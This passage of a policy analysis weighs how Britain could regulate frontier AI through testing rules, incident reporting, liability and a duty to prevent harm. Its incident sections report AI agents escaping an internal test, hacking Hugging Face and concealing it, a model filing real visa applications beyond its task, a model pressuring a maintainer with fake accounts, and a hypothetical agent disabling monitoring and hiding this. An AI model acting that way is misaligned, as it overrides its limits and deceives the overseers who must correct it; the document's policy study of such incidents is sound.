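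This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a product at a cost to itself. But OpenAI alone made the decision, under standards it had written and could change, and no British authority could have required it. Shelving a product also does not delete the model, and a licence needed only for release would not have limited how OpenAI used the model internally.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did so, a regulator whose powers began at release would never see that company's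 most dangerous models. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown why keeping a model internal does not make it safe, a point Anthropic also made to Axios.

Internal models can also help create their successors. AISI wrote to the prime minister on 29 November that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. AISI also called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, according to the transcript of the letter that Byrne published. If a company let a flawed model design the training for the next one, the flaw might be passed on before any outsider had tested either model.

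Rules could begin by requiring developers to notify the authority before large training runs. The developer would say roughly how much computation it planned to use, what abilities it expected the model to have and how it would protect the weights. The authority would need a power to object, but it should rarely use it at this stage, because the model could not yet be tested. Officials would mainly use the notice to plan when to prepare their tests.

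Testing needs its own rules. Before asking a model to attack computer systems, a developer would have to isolate the test network, limit the model's credentials and have people watching who could cut the connection. An outside evaluator could try to break out of the network before the test begins. These conditions would address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack much more directly than any rule about sales.

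A fuller review would come before wide internal use. "Wide" needs a definition, because researchers have to run a model to study it. The review could apply when a model gets access to the company's main code, works for long periods without supervision or helps to train another model. Internal models change often, so approval should cover a range of permitted uses and set limits on capability. If a new version exceeded a limit, the developer would have to pause wide internal use and return to the authority.

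City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wants binding international rules with "tripwires" for highly powerful models, so that developers have to test them and fit off switches. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers went much further, asking Andy Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A ban would also need much of what a licensing system needs, since someone would have to define what was forbidden and inspect companies to check whether they were building it.

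Inspection is the weak point of all these proposals in Britain. Google DeepMind has laboratories in London that an official could visit, but most frontier training and internal use take place in the United States. Britain could make access to records about internal models a condition of selling public models there. It could not easily check that the records were complete, so protected whistleblowers would be very important.

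### Who should hold the powers

AISI is a strong candidate to hold the power to stop a model because it has the specialists and could act the same day it found a serious danger, without explaining the evidence to another body. But *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Letting it halt products would end the separation between testers and enforcers that helps to keep developers open with its staff. AISI might also be slow to stop a model it had tested without objection, because that would mean admitting it had missed something.

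Ministers have access to intelligence and answer to Parliament, so they are well placed to respond to a sudden threat to national security. They are much less suited to routine decisions, because the minister for AI works partly from the business department, which wants investment from the companies whose models might be stopped, and because a foreign government can put pressure on a minister in private. The Commerce Department's handling of Fable shows the risk of leaving the power to stop a model with a political department under loosely written law.

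A separate regulator is better suited to making ordinary licensing and stopping decisions. Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights and sponsors the superintelligence bill, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A regulator covering everything from recruitment software to frontier models might spend most of its time on individual complaints, so its frontier team would need its own budget and leadership. Setting up a new body could also take years. Parliament could place the team inside Ofcom at first, since Ofcom already enforces duties on large foreign technology companies.

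When AISI reported a serious danger, the regulator would decide what to do and publish its reasons. Ministers would keep a narrow emergency power to suspend a model for, say, 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it. The regulator would still need its own engineers, because a developer appealing against an order would bring many engineers to the tribunal.

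## Reporting and investigating incidents

A regulator needs to know that something has gone wrong before it can use a power to stop a model. Tests before release will miss some dangers, and the developer is often the first to see signs of them. An incident-reporting law requires the developer to tell a public authority, which can then warn other users of the model and investigate the cause.

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of incident reporting a "concerning gap" in the government's plans. It cited more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Few of those can have involved frontier models, and journalists rarely hear about failures inside a laboratory. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of a reporting duty among the ten gaps it identified.

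### What a reporting duty needs

A workable law has six parts:

- a definition of an incident, and of a near miss
- a named person or company that must report
- a deadline, and a rule for when it starts
- an authority that receives the report
- protection for confidential detail, such as an unrepaired weakness
- a power to investigate, because a first report is often incomplete or wrong.

Legislators also have to decide what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the policy goal as a separate design choice. An authority that wants to punish breaches needs evidence against particular companies, while one that wants to prevent further accidents needs engineers to admit mistakes, which they may not do if they are reporting to a prosecutor.

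The definition of an incident is the hardest part to write. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance with a useful one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

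Hoefer's main example is an Anthropic model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, so a law about cyber attacks might not have covered the episode.

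The guidance excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. That distinction is useful to researchers but would be a poor trigger for a legal deadline. In the first hours, a company may not know whether an attacker or its own model was responsible, and it could delay reporting until it found out. A British reporting duty should depend on what the agent did and leave the cause for a later report.

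*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests instead that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, and that the law define an incident by reference to that case. This would give each company a definite standard. But a company that wrote a vague case might have very little to report, a problem that vague safety frameworks already cause.

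### Two incidents and who heard about them

When OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, no British law required OpenAI to tell ministers or AISI. Hugging Face may have had to report the attack if it exposed personal data. But a victim can report a break-in without knowing that a model caused it, so officials also need to hear from the company running the model.

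The EU's AI Office had to follow up OpenAI's voluntary account with formal requests. California had a reporting duty in force under S.B. 53, but it is doubtful whether it applied. The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did try to conceal what they had done, so OpenAI might have had to report under that heading, though a lawyer could dispute how nearly every part of that definition applies.

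The other case occurred in July 2026, when AISI, a government tester, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted. AISI published its investigation and Anthropic published its own assessment in October, about three months after the test. No AI statute required either of them to tell the maintainer, Parliament or the public.

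A duty that bound only developers would not cover a case like this. Government testers and private evaluators often run models with the safeguards removed, and they may notice a failure before the developer does. The duty should fall on whoever is running the model as well as on its developer. AISI should not be the only body to investigate its own accidents, even if its account is honest.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

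Britain took its first statutory step on 26 October 2026, when the House of Lords added a government clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 regulations that protect essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* describes these regulations as the UK's only cross-sector cyber security rules. The bill extends them to data centres, larger firms that run other organisations' IT, and companies that manage large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances.

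Ministers had published the clause only a week earlier. According to Telecompaper, it is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them happening again. That purpose would justify some of the inspection powers that Smith criticised, since officials would struggle to explain why an agent failed without examining it. Smith adds that ministers could make developers test their own models and penalise those that refuse.

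The clause will change little for companies until ministers make regulations under it. They will have to decide what counts as an AI incident, whether companies must report near misses, and how quickly reports are due. The Commons had finished its stages of the bill in June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, so MPs could consider the clause only when the bill returned with the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

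The bill was not yet law in early December. Both Houses have to agree on the same text, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The bill is much more specific about ordinary cyber incidents. A regulated organisation must send a basic notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both go to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. The duty also covers serious security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. Data centres and digital and IT service providers must then identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what happened.

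In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed a small addition to these reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Each report would record whether the incident involved a kind of autonomous system failure that was new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. Adding a line like that to an existing form would be an easy way to start collecting near misses.

### Whether the bill reaches model developers

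Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier". The bill's text supports only part of this claim.

Regulators can designate a company as critical if an essential service depends on it, but the version of the bill that the Lords examined in September limited this to direct suppliers. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed including companies that supply the service "through one or more intermediaries". They explain in the UK Parliament amendment paper that this would let regulators look beyond immediate contractual suppliers. Under the September wording, a regulator could designate a developer that sells model access directly to an electricity network, but probably not one whose model the network uses through another firm's software, or one whose published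 weights the network's engineers downloaded for free.

A developer might also count as a provider of a "relevant digital service", a category that includes search engines. The August list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes an amendment that Baroness Kidron tabled to find out whether this category covers large language models and chatbots. Companies should know whether they are covered, and ministers could settle the question by using another power in the bill to bring new sectors under the rules.

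Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the bill covers the newly regulated businesses if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

British regulators could therefore oversee some foreign developers through what they supply in the UK, but training a frontier model does not by itself bring a company under the bill. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were in an internal test and AISI was running Mythos 5 for research. Neither event would clearly have required a report unless the new regulations go further than the rest of the bill.

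### A plan for AI emergencies

In his October statement Narayan also promised a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. It would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department are working on the plans. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to handling.

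The October announcements gave the new capability no budget, staff numbers or legal powers. It would need some powers to be useful. If an agent on an American server were attacking the company that supplies software to British hospitals, officials would have to work out which model it runs on, reach someone at the developer who could cut off its access at any hour, and make sure the records survive. A frontier law could require each developer to keep an emergency contact on duty and to preserve its logs from the moment it suspects an incident.

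The American guidance already recommends much of this. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system runs again. A company with something to hide can ignore voluntary guidance, so Britain would do better to make at least the record-keeping compulsory.

### One incident under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a large developer discovers in March 2027 that its model, working as a customer's coding agent, has disabled the developer's monitoring, hidden this and broken into another company's network. Nobody is hurt. The developer operates in California and New York and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. We assume that the event is serious enough to meet the American definitions and that the developer resolves it 40 days after discovering it.

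| Days after discovery | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Report due to the state's new AI office | |
| 5 | | | First report due to the AI Office |
| 15 | Report due to the Office of Emergency Services | | |
| 33 | | | Update due, four weeks after the first report |
| 100 | | | Final report due, 60 days after resolution |

The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company would have ten days to report a death and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but only two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline for infrastructure makes sense because an attack on a power grid, for example, may still be spreading while officials wait for the report. California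 also has a faster rule, which requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Fifteen days is too long for an attack that is still under way, because other customers may be running the same model without knowing about the fault. But a very short deadline would have engineers filling in forms when they should be containing the damage. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill handles both problems well by requiring a few basic facts within 24 hours and a fuller account within 72. A British frontier law could copy this timetable and then require a final report like the one in the Code, which covers the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the company's corrections.

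All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a 24-hour rule would have made little difference.

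A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline. Lawmakers could require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. The Code already expects signatories to search media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give customers and outsiders a clear way to report problems. A regulator could also ask when each incident happened and when the company discovered it, and investigate companies with unusually long gaps between the two.

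### Why companies may not report

Nobody knows how many AI incidents go unreported. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told US senators that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). Their accusation did not include a count of incidents. Voluntary disclosure does sometimes work, as when Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

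A regulator with reports from more than one source could make a rough estimate. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, while victims, evaluators and whistleblowers independently report 20, and eight incidents appear on both lists. The outsiders' list suggests that developers reported eight incidents in every 20, or 40%. If that rate holds generally:

estimated total = 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100

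About 60 incidents would then be missing from the developers' reports. The true number would probably be higher, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a quiet one to appear on both lists. Even a bad estimate like this would give the regulator a reason to inspect companies' logs.

Companies have a motive to say little about incidents. A candid report explains what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. American aviation partly addresses this problem by protecting pilots who report. They can report close calls to NASA, which cannot discipline them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

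Britain could have developers report near misses to AISI in confidence and serious incidents to a regulator with powers to investigate. The law could stop the regulator from using a prompt and honest near-miss report as the basis for a fine. This protection should not cover companies that lie in their reports, or the underlying facts, which an injured person may need to prove a claim for compensation.

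### Reports that nobody has time to read

A broad definition can also produce too many reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The purchase was plainly uninstructed, but people may disagree about whether it was "significant". Officials will soon stop reading carefully if companies have to report every such purchase, but a company that may use its own judgement can also leave out a case where an agent quietly gave itself access to a colleague's files.

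The work of checking reports can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents carry out a million tasks a day in Britain and one in 100,000 leads to a reportable event. The authority would receive ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. If a specialist needs two days to check each one, that is 7,300 working days a year, or about 33 full-time people. Reading reports would occupy nearly a third of AISI's specialists and leave them no time to visit a company or rerun a test.

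One proposal quoted by Bloomberg Government would require reports of events with grave consequences, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure, and make reports voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would limit the number of reports, but reporting would have been voluntary for the visa applications and for most of the early warnings that make near misses worth collecting.

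A British law could instead require near-miss reports only from frontier developers, in a standard monthly file. Software could group similar failures, and specialists could study any that kept recurring or appeared at several companies. An incident would need a report within 24 hours only if it caused serious harm, or if an agent escaped its controls and reached someone else's systems. The attack on Hugging Face would have met that test on the first day OpenAI knew of it, and so would AISI's own incident in July.

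## Liability and a general duty to prevent harm

A government could write few rules and instead make developers pay for the damage their models cause. Officials would then not have to work out in advance what careful development looks like. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that this route deserves attention because a regulatory regime for frontier AI would probably need Congress to act, whereas injured people can already sue.

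People harmed by AI can sue in Britain too. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on accidental harm from AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law could largely deal with such harm without special liability rules. The statement does not bind the courts, which have decided few such cases.

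### Suing over an AI mistake

Suppose a hospital manages prescriptions with an AI assistant that a software company built on a frontier developer's model. A nurse tells the assistant to tidy up a patient's record. It also changes a dose, and nobody notices until the patient is seriously ill.

The patient cannot sue the assistant, because AI has no legal personality. An employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong, but SCL explains that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system. So the patient has to find a person or company to blame.

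Contracts will settle many disputes between the companies involved, but the patient has no contract with the software company or the developer. The software company may also be in what A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle", where it has to pay the hospital but the developer's terms stop it from recovering the money. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this sort of arrangement.

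Without a contract, the patient's main claim is in negligence, which has four steps.

The patient must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. This is easy against the hospital. The taskforce thought an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a software company's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the company. The software company may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that staff would struggle to spot. A duty is hardest to show against the developer of a general-purpose model. The taskforce thought the developer was unlikely to owe one for uses that it could not foresee or that had not had enough testing.

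Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a developer has reported in its own system card that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions, it will struggle to argue that the changed dose was unforeseeable.

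A victim of deliberate misuse has a much weaker case. The taskforce compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model could do far more damage, though it still expects successful claims to be very rare. The comparison also leaves out the fact that a developer running a closed model can monitor and refuse requests, whereas a manufacturer cannot supervise a knife after selling it.

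The second step is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. Judges will look at testing, expert evidence and industry guidance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* warns that under this test in American law, a developer that did all the standard safety work would probably escape liability for a scam run on a jailbroken model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. English judges can find a common practice careless, but the claimant needs experts who can say what a better developer would have done.

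Causation comes next. The patient has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, and a model that gives different answers to the same request makes this difficult. Suppose the developer left out a safeguard. Experts simulate the task and find that the model changes the dose wrongly six times in 1,000 without the safeguard and four times with it. The chance that the missing safeguard caused this patient's injury is:

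(6 − 4) ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

That is below 50%, so the claim fails. Every other patient in the same position also loses, and the developer pays nothing even though its omission caused a third of the injuries.

Courts can soften this rule. They may draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep records, which is another reason for a duty to preserve logs. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos-related cancer recover damages from employers who had materially increased their risk, because science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, so a business whose files an AI agent deleted could not rely on it.

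Finally, the claimant must have suffered a loss that the law compensates. Injury and damage to property qualify, but English courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. If an AI agent brought down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a day's trade and have no claim against the developer. A court can also reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault, for example by ignoring warnings.

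### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Following industry practice would be no defence, so the developer has a reason to look for new precautions. It would also have to pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might hold back a useful model for that reason.

Britain has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property, but generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product such as a car. The patient's assistant is software that the hospital uses online, so the Act probably does not cover it.

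The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October 2026. Its *Product liability* proposes to cover software and AI systems however companies deliver them, and to compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, a court could presume the product defective unless the defendant showed otherwise. UK representatives of foreign producers could also be liable.

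The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to report late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so claimants are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

The EU has moved faster than the UK. Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to implement the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If a defective model is a component of another product, the claimant can sue both the model's developer and the company that made the final product.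 Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

This would make the patient's case much easier in France than in England. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A company hacked by an escaped agent could not claim.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped that company. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that the AI Act does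 not address private-law liability. Businesses therefore have to rely on the separate negligence laws of 27 countries.

### When the damage is more than a company can pay

Even perfect liability rules give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe it could not pay for. Suppose a company worth £10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion in damage:

- expected damage: £100 billion ÷ 1,000 = £100 million a year
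- the most the company can expect to pay: £10 billion ÷ 1,000 = £10 million a year

Now suppose a safeguard costing £30 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent £50 million of expected damage but save the company only £5 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability would not change this, because the company still cannot lose more than it has. The problem is smaller for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars, but a large group can put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

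The usual reply is compulsory insurance. British employers must already insure against injuries to their staff, and drivers against injuries to other people. If the law required the company in the example to hold £60 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least £60 million a year. An insurer that understood the safeguard would cut the premium by £30 million, enough to cover the safeguard's cost. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's work.

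Developers would struggle to find an insurer. £60 billion is a very large sum to risk on one customer, and nobody has the accident records to tell whether the chance of such a loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A flaw in one model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas car insurers rely on most drivers not crashing at once. If insurers could not tell careful developers from careless ones, they would charge both the same, and insurance would weaken the incentive to take care.

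British law makes the operator of a nuclear site strictly liable and requires it to have insurance or other financial security, but caps its liability at a sum that rises to €1.2 billion. Inspectors and licences provide most of the protection against accidents whose damage would exceed the cap. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose combining liability with detailed safety documentation for frontier AI. They argue that secrecy about developers' safety measures makes liability hard to establish.

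Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested that courts could instead award extra damages after a smaller accident that might easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. English courts award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, so Parliament would have to authorise this. Judges would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been.

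Compulsory insurance looks more useful for moderate losses, such as a week's disruption at several hospitals, than for the catastrophes that frontier laws mainly target. It would at least ensure that victims of a small developer's mistake were compensated.

### A duty that applies before anyone is hurt

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. Unlike liability, such a duty would let a regulator act before an accident. But no developer of a general-purpose model can prevent all harm, because somebody will misuse it. The Act would therefore have to specify how much effort developers must make.

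Under the tested formula in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers, and avoid exposing other people to risks to their health or safety, so far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a tunnel wall collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that these words require a company to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

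The company in the insurance example would therefore have to buy the £30 million safeguard, which prevents £50 million of expected damage. It would probably have to buy it even at £70 million, since that is more than the benefit but not grossly more. The duty corrects the weakness in liability because it also counts harm beyond what the company could pay for.

The 1974 Act also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that it could not reasonably have done more. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk from bacteria in its cooling towers, without proof that anyone had inhaled them. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that ran a dangerous test on an insecure network, even if no one was harmed.

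The Health and Safety Executive and local councils enforce the Act. Inspectors can order a company to correct a breach by a deadline or to stop an activity that risks serious injury, and courts can impose unlimited fines. Approved codes of practice supply the detail, and a company that did not follow one has to prove in court that it complied in another way. Victims cannot claim damages simply because a company broke one of the Act's general duties. Legislators drafting a frontier AI law would have to decide whether to allow such claims.

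The Online Safety Act 2023 is a less encouraging precedent. Ministers proposed a single duty of care for online companies in 2019. Four years later, Parliament passed an Act with more than 200 sections, and Ofcom could enforce the first duties on illegal content only from March 2025. The Act requires services to assess risks and take proportionate measures. A service that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying. This gives it more certainty than health and safety law would, but little reason to do anything the codes leave out.

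The Online Safety Act also applies only to particular kinds of service. In January 2026 Narayan answered a question to ministers about placing a duty of care for children's safety on generative AI companies. He said the Act covered AI services that let users share content with one another, search live websites or publish pornography. A chatbot that did none of these could fall outside it. In March the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, while the government preferred to extend the Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. A general duty on developers would not need amending each time a company invented a new kind of service.

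### American authorities and general law

California's S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a general duty on frontier developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An article in Lawfare supported this wording because it focused on the people who build AI systems instead of treating the technology as if it acted alone.

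US federal authorities have turned to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a power that long predates AI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in October. The agency reportedly began its investigation that summer and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

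The FTC did not need a new statute or a compute threshold to start its investigation, and a false safety claim about any model can be deceptive. But a developer that honestly describes a dangerous model does not deceive anyone. To call its conduct unfair, the agency must show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company disobeys. So far the investigation is evidence that general law can get information from developers, but not yet that it can change what they do.

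Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. A company can fairly complain if it learns what the law required only after an investigation begins. Lawsuits carry the same risk, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways.

A British duty to prevent harm would also be vague at first. Health and safety inspectors can draw on decades of accidents when they judge a precaution, but a developer and a regulator might differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the chance that a model will escape its controls. With estimates that uncertain, the "grossly disproportionate" test would settle only the easy cases, though some of those are important. For example, cutting a test network off from the internet costs little, and a developer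 would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable after what happened to Hugging Face.

The duty would therefore work best alongside specific rules on access and incident reporting. Parliament should limit the duty to severe harms, or the regulator could spend years arguing about harms such as job losses and bad advice. Parliament could also delay prosecutions until the regulator had published its first code, while letting inspectors order urgent corrections from the start.

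## Foreign developers, access to models and international agreement

Most of the companies that a British frontier law would bind are American, and ministers give this as their main reason for not passing one. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. Controlling them was therefore "not something any one country could pass a law for", according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*.

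The case against a law combines three predictions. Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated. Unnamed officials fear that AISI could lose its chance to test those models early if there were a new regulator. According to Constantin, Reynolds also complained about proposing rules with no one to regulate, implying that British orders would have no force against a company in California.

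Reynolds was responding to calls both to slow frontier AI down and to regulate it. His argument is much stronger against slowing it down, because Parliament cannot slow a training run in Texas. Requiring developers to have a model tested before they sell it in Britain is a far more modest aim, and individual countries already regulate at that level. South Korea, which has a smaller population than Britain, has had a frontier AI statute since January 2026, although its safety duties concern risk management and do not include a government test.

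Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it already does for cars and medicines made abroad. A Japanese carmaker has to meet British safety standards to sell in Britain, even though Parliament has no say over its factory. Byrne is right about Parliament's authority, but whether AI developers would accept the terms or leave the British market depends on their incentives. Carmakers have never had much reason to think that Britain needs their cars more than they need British buyers, while AI developers may think Britain needs their models more.

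### Would developers withhold their models?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on delayed access to models. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

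Those percentages come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Together they roughly match the study's 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the cases to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text models. Britain kept the EU's data protection rules when it left and still has broadly similar ones, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to say how they applied to language models. Britain could learn from this by publishing guidance before a new duty begins.

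The delays rarely affected the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held first place, but European companies could build applications on it from the day of the American launch. Of the four developers, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found none for publicly released models.

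Smith cites the 7% figure as proof that "regulatory friction" is already delaying British access to frontier models. This overstates the evidence, because some of the British cases had other causes and none involved the top-ranked model. Smith's argument about why delay matters is stronger. In October 2026 researchers using OpenAI's tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. A British security team that gets such a tool a month late may spend that month facing attackers who already have it. A testing law could reduce this danger by letting vetted defenders use a model while AISI is still examining it.

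The study is weakest in explaining why launches were late. Companies seldom publish their real reasons for a late launch, and one whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator. The headline percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a flagship. Because the study uses the American release as its baseline, it would miss a rule that made a company launch later everywhere.

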